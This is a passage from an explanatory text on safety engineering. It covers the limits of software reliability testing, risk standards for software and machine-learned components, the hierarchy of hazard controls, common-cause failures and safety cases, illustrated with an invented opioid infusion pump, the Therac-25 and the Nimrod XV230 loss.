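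The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began making odd edits. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had been only a nuisance. AECL reused code in the Therac-25 whose faults the older hardware had hidden, but removed much of that hardware. Leveson and Turner warn against treating the repair of one fault as a cure, because software always contains another bug.

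### How far testing can go

The limit used earlier for the pump's clamp also applies to software tests. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$, provided the trials resemble real use. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after each fix, because the fix may have introduced another fault. AECL's quality manager told users that the Therac-25 software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant hours of use. Even with no failures, that would support a 95% upper bound of only about one failure per 900 hours.

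| Upper bound wanted, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The bottom row shows civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

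They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Separate versions can still help, but multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they fail together isn't justified.

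Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a paper published in the same year, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion, or start with strong reasons for confidence. A good development process is only a weak reason. If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails.

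These results do not rule out statistical testing. Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of only 16 days for a program that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown system might fit this case, though they caution that slow systems usually take longer to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

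The pump falls in between. If a simulated start takes one second, three million starts take 35 days. If none fails, that puts the failure probability below one in a million, which still allows two failures over the fleet's two million infusions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made such testing easier, but warn that the test equipment then becomes the source of doubt. For example, a test in which the simulated nurse never types quickly would have missed the fault at Tyler.

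### Setting the rigour of the work

The US Department of Defense accepts in MIL-STD-882E that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", in a passage quoted by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools. Engineers still rate the severity of the accident. Instead of estimating the probability that the software will fail, they rate how much control it has over the hazard. The two ratings give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work. A conference presentation by Whitford reproduces the matrix:

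| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Autonomous: nothing else can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
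| 4 Influential: people use the output in decisions but need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigour", meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software.

| Index | Minimum work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
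| 2 | As for 1, without the code analysis | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers agree that the software has no safety impact | None |

If the team completes the work, it uses the results to reassess the hazard, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives the armed services more detailed guidance on the tasks.

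The pump's motor-control software could kill a sleeping patient before anyone notices, so it is rated autonomous and Catastrophic, with an index of 1. If the engineers add a mechanical limiter that caps the flow whatever the software commands, the software becomes semi-autonomous, but its index stays at 1. The limiter makes a death less likely, but the team still has to read the code.

The Therac-25's turntable software would also have had an index of 1. In 1986 AECL told the FDA that the software had no single test plan. Under the Department's rules, that gap would probably have been presented to a manager as a High risk, whereas AECL's fault tree gave a reassuringly low probability of 10⁻¹¹.

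Other industries also apply more rigour where the danger is greater. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each tied to a range of failure rates. For a system that runs continuously, the highest level corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. Software teams follow lists of techniques that become more demanding at each level. In the car industry's ISO 26262, engineers choose a level from A to D by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could avoid the accident. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard on military projects, partly because the military standard gives little detail on which measures suit which risk.

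Careful work does not guarantee a particular failure rate, though readers of IEC 61508 may infer that it does because the standard puts rates and techniques under the same level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following it entitles them to claim. The Department's index avoids that problem because it is never converted into a probability. Engineers instead make a less satisfying but more defensible judgment of how far the completed work has reduced the risk.

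### What changes when a part is learned

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, while in machine learning, a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until a model gives good answers on a set of examples. Suppose the manufacturer adds a learned breathing monitor to the pump that reads a chest sensor and stops the motor when breathing becomes dangerously slow.

Nobody can write a full specification for this monitor. A doctor can define slow breathing as fewer than eight breaths a minute, but cannot define what a breath looks like in the signal from every patient who coughs, snores or rolls over. The model has to learn that from training examples. Code analysis reveals less than usual, because the program that runs the model may be short and correct while the behaviour depends on learned numbers that no reviewer can check against a requirement.

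A good average in the test data can also mask a weakness in one group of patients. If the monitor catches every dangerous episode in 3,000 independent test recordings, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000. If only 60 of those recordings came from patients with sleep apnoea, whose breathing most needs watching, the bound for them is 3/60, or 5%.

The hospital may later change how it uses the pump, for example by buying a different chest sensor or starting to treat children. The monitor could then become less accurate even though its parameters haven't changed. Retraining may fix this, but it produces a new model, and the old test results are only weak evidence of how that model will perform. These problems are harder to manage with general-purpose models because their users keep choosing new tasks.

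### SOTIF, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Car makers faced a version of this problem with cameras and radar. An emergency braking system can have no broken parts or programming errors and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so the industry wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards caused by an intended function that is inadequate for the situation, or by foreseeable misuse.

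Engineers using SOTIF look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use, and they test widely to find unknown ones. For the breathing monitor, a triggering condition might be a heavy blanket that moves with the bed's air mattress, so that the sensor registers breaths after the patient has stopped breathing. The team could add a second kind of sensor or forbid the monitor's use on those beds. But the team cannot count the scenarios it has not thought of, and the limits of testing apply to those scenarios too.

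Researchers at the University of York designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) to explain how to build a safety case for a particular trained model, which SOTIF does not do. AMLAS has six stages, and at each one the team produces evidence and an argument for the safety case.

| AMLAS stage | What the team might do for the breathing monitor |
| --- | --- |
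| Scope the assurance | Start from the hazard "too much opioid" and define what the monitor must contribute |
| Set safety requirements | Require it to detect slow breathing within 30 seconds, including when the patient moves |
| Manage the data | Show that the recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced across patients |
| Train the model | Record why the team chose this type of model and these settings |
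| Verify the model | Test it on recordings that the developers have never seen |
| Deploy the model | Test it in the pump, and plan what happens when the sensor slips off |

A reviewer can use these stages to find where an argument is weak. If the monitor fails on children, for instance, the reviewer can check whether the requirements and the data covered them. But AMLAS sets no pass mark, so a team still has to justify how many recordings are enough. It also starts from the system's safety requirements, so a hazard that the earlier analysis missed will not appear in the model's requirements either. AMLAS is intended mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

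ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to the car industry. It extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI components, sets out a life cycle for datasets as well as for the model, and requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before an industry is ready for a full standard.

### Aviation and military guidance

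Aviation regulators have moved cautiously. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished models that are frozen after training from models that keep learning in service. Models that keep learning are much harder to approve because they soon differ from the version that was tested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance the same year for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks developers for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data and training that supplements the usual evidence about code. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

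Revision F of MIL-STD-882 is still unpublished, so military engineers have no new AI provisions and have to fit machine-learned parts into the 2012 software categories. The Department of the Air Force still uses those categories, relabelled A to E, in a supplement it issued in May 2026 for one test complex.

Outside the standard, the announcement *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* describes safety precepts for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems, along with an assessment of the state of AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the US Army aviation and missile safety office's work on certifying such software and collecting the data to support it. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a draft scheme under which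 military staff and contractors would report AI systems that cause unintended harm or operate outside approved limits.

Under the 2012 categories, a breathing monitor that was a patient's only protection against an overdose would be classed as autonomous and Catastrophic. The team would have to analyse its code, but would learn little from this about whether the monitor recognises a breath. They would learn more from the evidence about data and testing that AMLAS calls for. If that evidence were weak, the engineers could still keep the mechanical limiter on the pump, so that the patient would have some protection if the monitor misread their breathing.

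## Eliminating hazards and controlling those that remain

A mechanical limiter on the pump protects patients from software errors, but not from a nurse who selects the wrong concentration, because the flow may look normal. Each hazard in the log needs its own controls, and some kinds of control work much better than others.

### The order of preference

The Department of Defense wants engineers to eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. It lists five options, from most to least effective. The right-hand column applies them to the kitchen with the boiling pot and the two-year-old.

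| Level | What engineers do | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Eliminate | Choose a design or material that does not have the hazard | Serve a cold supper |
| 2. Change the design | Make the accident less severe or less likely | Boil a cupful of water instead of a potful |
| 3. Engineered features | Add something that blocks or interrupts the accident | Fit a rail along the front of the stove |
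| 4. Warnings | Alert people to the danger | Hang a bell on the kitchen door |
| 5. Signs, procedures, training, protective equipment | Tell people how to avoid the danger, or shield them from it | Teach the child to stay away from the stove |

Each level depends more on people than the one above it. A cold supper protects the child even if nobody is paying attention. A cupful of water can still burn the child, but less badly, and this control also works without anyone's attention. The rail works until someone removes it for cleaning and forgets to put it back. The bell helps only if the cook hears it, takes it seriously and is close enough to act. The last control requires a two-year-old to remember a rule every time, unprompted.

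The 2000 edition of the standard had four levels because it combined eliminating a hazard and reducing it by design into one. It also told engineers not to rely on written warnings alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. The 2012 edition extends that advice to procedures, training and protective equipment, but says only that engineers "should" avoid relying on them.

### What the evidence shows

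*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies found in searches that ended in July 2015. Engineering controls were generally the most effective. In controlled before-and-after studies with up to a year of follow-up, engineering controls cut the odds of injury by 72%. Teaching workers about the danger cut the odds by 10%, which could easily be due to chance.

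The 72% reduction comes from very few studies, and randomised evidence over the same period showed a reduction of only 28%, which could also be due to chance. Effects were larger where workers did not have to decide whether to use the control, as with hospital equipment designed to prevent needle injuries. Some efforts to change behaviour also worked. Counselling, for example, roughly halved the odds of injury after one to three years, though only two studies measured this. The review supports the general preference for changing equipment over changing people's behaviour, but it does not test the more detailed ranking of controls, such as whether warnings work better than procedures.

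Infusion pumps provide better evidence on warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. Like the invented pump, these pumps had soft limits, which a nurse can override, and hard limits, which block the dose. They also warned nurses who changed the rate by a large amount in one step.

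The pumps produced about 33 alerts per 100 infusions that used the drug library. Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override and changed the settings in response to the other 3.6%. Many overrides were probably correct, since a nurse may have good reason to raise a dose quickly, but the data do not show which were mistakes.

Hard limits produced far fewer alerts but accounted for 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches". That figure overstates the benefit of hard limits, because the researchers counted every attempt to exceed one as a catch. A nurse can also get past a hard limit by running the pump without its drug library, as staff did for 4% of all infusions. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports a share of 13%.

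Nurses' double-checks show how a procedure can weaken in practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give medication at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did some kind of check on most of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

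These required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to check a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because they were paying more attention. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well such checks work, but it does show that nurses rarely did the independent checks the hospital had asked for.

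*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse hindered double-checking. More training would not fix any of these problems.

Other evidence on double-checking is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found three good-quality studies, only one of which linked the practice to significantly fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 without. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If these error rates and checking times applied to the same ward, preventing one error would take about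 124 hours of checking.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should still use independent checks, but judiciously. Using them is sensible for a few high-risk drugs, provided the second nurse has time to do the check independently.

### Five controls for one pump hazard

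The table gives one possible control at each level for the wrong-concentration overdose, in which a nurse selects 1 mg/mL for a 5 mg/mL bag. The prices are invented, and the nursing time is based on an assumed 6.4 minutes for each of the fleet's 200,000 infusions a year.

| Level | Control | Cost | What it leaves uncontrolled | New hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stock only 1 mg/mL bags and remove the choice of concentration from the screen | More bag changes for patients on high doses | Bags that the pharmacy fills wrongly | Untreated pain if 1 mg/mL bags run out |
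| 2 | Replace the 5 mg/mL bag with a 2 mg/mL one | Strong bags run out 2.5 times as fast | A mix-up still doubles the dose | More door openings, so more chances for the clamp to stick |
| 3 | Fit a barcode reader that keeps the motor off unless the bag matches the selection | $300,000 for 1,000 pumps, plus upkeep | Bags with the wrong label | A torn label delays pain relief |
| 4 | Add a chest sensor and an alarm for slow breathing | $1 million a year for disposable sensors | Patients whom nobody reaches in time | Nuisance alarms |
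| 5 | Have a second nurse compare the bag with the screen | About 21,000 nursing hours a year | Mistakes that both nurses make | Less time for other patients |

At $40 an hour, the nurses' time for the procedure costs about $850,000 a year, nearly three times the one-off price of the barcode readers. This cost is easy to miss because the hospital doesn't have to buy anything.

False alarms could make the breathing alarm much less useful. Suppose one infusion in 10,000 has the wrong concentration, which is 20 cases a year, and the alarm detects 19 of them. If the sensor also causes a false alarm in half of all infusions, there will be 100,000 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 5,000 would be due to a wrong concentration, and nurses would learn to expect a loose sensor whenever the alarm sounds.

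Hospitals can reduce nuisance alarms from smart pumps by adjusting the limits in the pumps' drug library. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital that changed its library after finding some limits too strict. But looser limits also let more real errors through.

Removing the strong bag is the best option for wards that rarely need it, but it is harder to justify for patients on very high doses. At 8 mg an hour, a 100 mL bag of the weaker solution lasts 12.5 hours, compared with 62.5 hours for the stronger one. The hospital group could keep strong bags on one or two wards, fit barcode readers to the pumps there, and require a second nurse only when someone overrides the reader.

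The engineers also need to check their choice with other specialists. The Department of Defense warns that a control designed for one discipline's needs can create hazards in another. A locked cover over the tube, for example, would deter someone from stealing the opioid but would also slow a nurse trying to pinch the tube during an overdose.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers usually want several layers of control for a hazard that can kill, so that if one fails, another can still work. They call this defence in depth, and the International AI Safety Report recommends it for general-purpose AI.

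In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the British psychologist James Reason developed what became known as the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes open, close and move as conditions change, so a hospital ward can be well protected in the afternoon and poorly protected at night.

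Reason distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are mistakes or rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse selecting the wrong concentration. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and may do no harm for years. Examples include the pump manufacturer's decision not to have pumps report their library version and AECL's decision to leave out some of the Therac-25's interlocks.

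The model helps investigators look beyond the last person to make a mistake. If the ward has one nurse for six patients and two kinds of bag with similar labels, replacing the nurse leaves most of the holes in place. But the model doesn't show how likely the holes are to line up, or whether one event can open several at once.

### How a shared cause defeats several layers

Suppose a hospital has three layers of control against the wrong-concentration overdose, and each stops 90% of the cases that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the share of cases that gets past all three is

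$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. But common-cause failures can defeat several layers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the layers together, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability $p$, the chance that all three fail is approximately

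$$P = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^3$$

The first term is the shared cause and the second is three separate failures. With $p = 0.1$, the results per 1,000 cases are:

| β | Three separate failures | Shared cause | Total that get through | Due to the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.97 | 1 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 5 | 5.9 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 10 | 10.7 | 93% |

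If only 1% of failures have a shared cause (β = 1%), twice as many cases get through as when all failures are independent. At 10%, nearly eleven times as many do. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness then lowers the total only from 10.7 to 10.1, whereas halving β to 5% lowers it to 5.9 without a new layer.

Shared causes matter even more when the layers are good. If each layer stops 99% of cases, three independent layers would let through one case in a million. With a β of 5%, about 500 in a million would get through.

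Estimates of β vary. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many industrial plants assume 1% to 5% for well-chosen and well-installed devices, and that β can be much higher where engineering practice is poor. Norwegian researchers who reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities found higher values than many data sources give. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides checklists for each type of equipment, based on operating experience.

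The model is crude because it suits a set of similar valves better than a mixture of machines and people, and it leaves out causes that make two layers fail but not the third. Here it mainly serves to show that the first calculation, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, is the best case.

For the pump, the three layers might be the barcode reader, the second nurse and the breathing alarm. If the pharmacy puts a 1 mg/mL label on a 5 mg/mL bag, the reader and the second nurse will both accept it, because they rely on the same label. The breathing alarm can still detect the overdose because it monitors the patient. If the hospital replaced the alarm with a third check of the label, it would still have three layers, but a single labelling error would get past all of them.

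Engineers can lower β by using layers that rely on different information, power supplies and maintenance staff. The second nurse should read the bag's label before hearing what the first nurse thinks is in it. A technician who services the reader and the alarm on the same afternoon could make the same mistake on both, so the hospital might schedule the jobs separately.

### The case against adding layers

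Perrow's objection that each safety device adds complexity also applies to layers of defence. The barcode reader needs software, a label format and an override, and each can fail or interact with the rest of the pump. A software update that changes the label format could stop every pump on a ward.

Layers of defence can also hide faults. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out in the 1990s that breaching one defence usually has no visible effect, because the others still hold. People under pressure to save time or money can therefore weaken the defences one by one without seeing any harm. The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid a programming error. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem in which each of two nurses pays less attention because the other is also checking.

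Defenders of layered protection reply that engineers can make hidden failures visible. Suppose the reader's motor lock fails silently at an average rate of once in ten years. If nobody tests it, it will be out of action for an average of about 37% of the pump's ten-year life. With prompt repairs, a yearly test reduces this to about 5%, and a monthly test to about 0.4%. A reader that checks its own lock at each start and reports any fault would reduce it further.

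The reply works for layers that are simple and easy to test. It is weaker for a layer that relies on a nurse noticing a mistake, since nobody can test a nurse's attention every month. It also doesn't answer Perrow's concern about interactions that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to start at the top of the order of preference, since a hospital that no longer stocks strong bags doesn't need layers of protection against mixing them up.

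### Signs of a poor choice of controls

A reviewer can sort the hazard log by level of control. If most entries rely on training or reminders to staff, the team probably started with the least effective controls. The log also lists the controls the team considered, so the reviewer can ask why the team rejected a design change. "Too expensive" is a weak reason if nobody has worked out the cost of the procedure used instead.

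Hospitals often choose weak controls even after serious accidents. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, studied 300 Australian investigations and classified 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. Only one in five investigations produced any strong recommendations. The researchers graded recommendations by type, with engineering controls as strong and training as weak, so these figures don't measure how well the recommendations worked. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed earlier research and also found that less than 7% of recommendations were strong.

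The control may also do little to address the cause. *Our first review*, an evaluation of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, describes a wrong dose of gentamicin that followed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. They did not explain what had been unclear or propose changing how the three communicated.

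An entry without an owner or a deadline may never lead to change. In *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital departments, 22% of 206 corrective actions had no person assigned to them and only 26% had a deadline. Only 8% of the actions involved improving a device.

The reviewer should also look for new hazards that the controls introduce. If the log lists a barcode reader but has no entry for a torn label, the team probably hasn't analysed the reader. Another warning sign is the same control listed under many different hazards. If thirty rows list "nurse monitors patient", all thirty depend at night on the same nurse, who has five other patients.

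## Checking the controls, making the safety case and accepting the remaining risk

Suppose the pump's manufacturer chooses the self-sealing tube, the barcode reader and the mechanical limiter. So far, the engineers have recorded in the log only what they expect these controls to do. Before a nurse connects the pump to a patient, the engineers have to check that each control is present and works, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

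### Verifying a control

The Department of Defense tells engineers to verify that each control is in place and to validate that it is effective. NASA uses the words slightly differently. Its engineers verify a product against its written requirements, then validate it by having typical users try it in realistic conditions. For example, a barcode reader could pass verification on a test bench but fail validation on a dark ward where nurses can't line up the label.

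NASA lists four methods of verification:

| Method | What engineers do | Example for the pump | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Look at the product, its drawings or its records | Confirm that the limiter is fitted | A limiter that is fitted but doesn't work |
| Demonstration | Have someone use the product, without detailed measurements | Ask nurses to change and scan a bag | Rare failures |
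| Test | Run the product in controlled conditions and record data | Pull the tube out 3,000 times and weigh any leak | Conditions that the testers left out |
| Analysis | Calculate or simulate, often before the product exists | Work out the highest flow the limiter allows | Mistakes in the model |

Testing usually takes the most resources, but the Department requires it when analysis or inspection cannot show whether a control is adequate. When a test isn't feasible, such as giving volunteers an overdose to test the breathing alarm, engineers can use models, mock-ups or comparisons with similar equipment.

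The Department also wants engineers to consider causing failures on purpose. For the pump, they could jam the clamp open, cut the power halfway through a scan, or command the motor to run at ten times the correct rate. These tests matter because most of the pump's controls act only when something else goes wrong.

The number of trials should be large enough to support the claimed failure rate. The fault tree is based on the assumption that the tube fails to seal one time in 1,000. By the 3/n rule used earlier, 3,000 trials without a leak would be just enough to support that figure, while 300 would support only a rate of one in 100.

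When a test gives an unexpected result, NASA has the testers stop and report it. They then work out whether the product or the test caused it, if possible before anyone dismantles the equipment. If engineers change the product, they may have to repeat the test, as the Mars Polar Lander team should have done after correcting the wiring of the leg sensors. NASA verifies a design once but runs a smaller set of acceptance checks on every unit it builds. Likewise, the manufacturer could run the 3,000 trials on a few pumps and then check the limiter on all 1,000.

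Controls that rely on people are harder to verify. *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a supplement for one US Air Force test complex, puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1. If analysts there rely on human action as a main control, they cannot rate the accident as less likely than Occasional.

### Closing an entry in the hazard log

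Entry H-07, the door clamp that sticks open, might now continue like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Control chosen | Self-sealing tube |
| Verification | 3,000 removals, no leaks; drawings inspected |
| Validation | Twelve nurses changed tubes on a mock ward in night lighting |
| Residual risk | 1D, Serious |
| Accepted by | Title, organisation, date and location of the signed document |
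| Status | Closed; reopen if the tube's design or supplier changes |

Closing the entry means that the engineers have finished and checked the agreed work and that someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk, though the hazard may still exist.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) recommends keeping an entry open until someone confirms that every control is complete. This can take years, because a control may depend on an operating procedure that nobody has written yet. Each control has its own owner. For example, the contractor might own a design change, while the training authority owns a course topic.

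Reports from the log should separate controls already in place from those only planned. Otherwise, a manager could accept a risk by counting on a barcode reader that no one has bought. The Ministry says that equipment should not enter service, or even trials, until the responsible people have formally declared that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. It allows exceptions for military need under strict guidelines.

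### What a safety case contains

The log may now hold dozens of closed entries, but a reader still has to work out whether the pump as a whole is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for concluding that it is. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that a safety case covers only a particular use of the system under stated conditions.

The author starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In the argument, the author explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why they together support the claim about the whole system. According to an older Ministry procedure, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), the evidence can be factual, historical, analytical, experimental or a matter of judgement.

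The safety case's author also has to state the context in which the system will be used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in either a care home or a factory. In the care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly. In the factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

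Developers do much of the analysis because they know the design, and independent reviewers then examine it. The greater the potential harm, the more independent those reviewers generally have to be. In many industries, work on the safety case starts early and continues throughout the system's life. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that infusion pump manufacturers present their safety evidence in a safety case, and some AI developers have begun to write them too.

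### A small safety case for the pump

The main claim is that the risk of an opioid overdose from the pump is acceptably low. The stated context is adult patients on general wards, 1 mg/mL and 5 mg/mL bags, and trained nurses who each look after up to six patients.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A sceptic's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team has found the important overdose hazards | FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and a comparison with incident reports | The same people did all the analyses |
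| An open door will not empty the bag into the patient | 3,000 removals of the tube without a leak | Every tube was clean |
| The pump will not start if the bag and the selected concentration differ | Tests with both bag strengths | The pharmacy may have put the wrong label on the bag |
| The limiter prevents an overdose if the software runs the motor too fast | Test with a deliberately faulty command | The limiter restricts liquid, not opioid |

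The second objection is that the test used clean tubes. Dried drug could jam the clamp and gum up the seal at the same time, and a test with clean tubes would not reveal this. The team should repeat the test with tubes that have been in use for several days.

The objection to the limiter is more serious. Suppose the engineers set the limiter at 8 mL an hour because the drug library blocks doses above 8 mg an hour. That flow delivers at most 8 mg of opioid an hour from a 1 mg/mL bag, but up to 40 mg from a 5 mg/mL bag. The test result is correct, but the stated context includes both bags and the result supports the claim only for the weaker one. The manufacturer could restrict the pump to the weaker bag or fit a limiter with a lower setting for the stronger one.

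A sceptic could also accept all four supporting claims and still reject the main one, because none of them covers a doctor who prescribes too much or a visitor who presses buttons while the patient sleeps. If the hospital moved the pumps to a children's ward, the safety case would no longer apply, even though all its test results would still be true.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes.

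*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The newspaper report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* traces the pipe's position to a design fault introduced in 1969. Engineers added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, which created new ways for fuel to escape. The compartment where the fire probably started had no fire detector or extinguisher.

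The fleet had a safety case that should have identified this danger. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry's team, which was supposed to oversee both companies, did not catch the errors.

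Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. The long record was real evidence, but much of it came from before engineers added in-flight refuelling. There had also been more recent warnings. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the review, says that earlier incidents should have been a "wake up call".

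Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that he also found faults in "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases.

### Confirmation bias, and whether safety cases work

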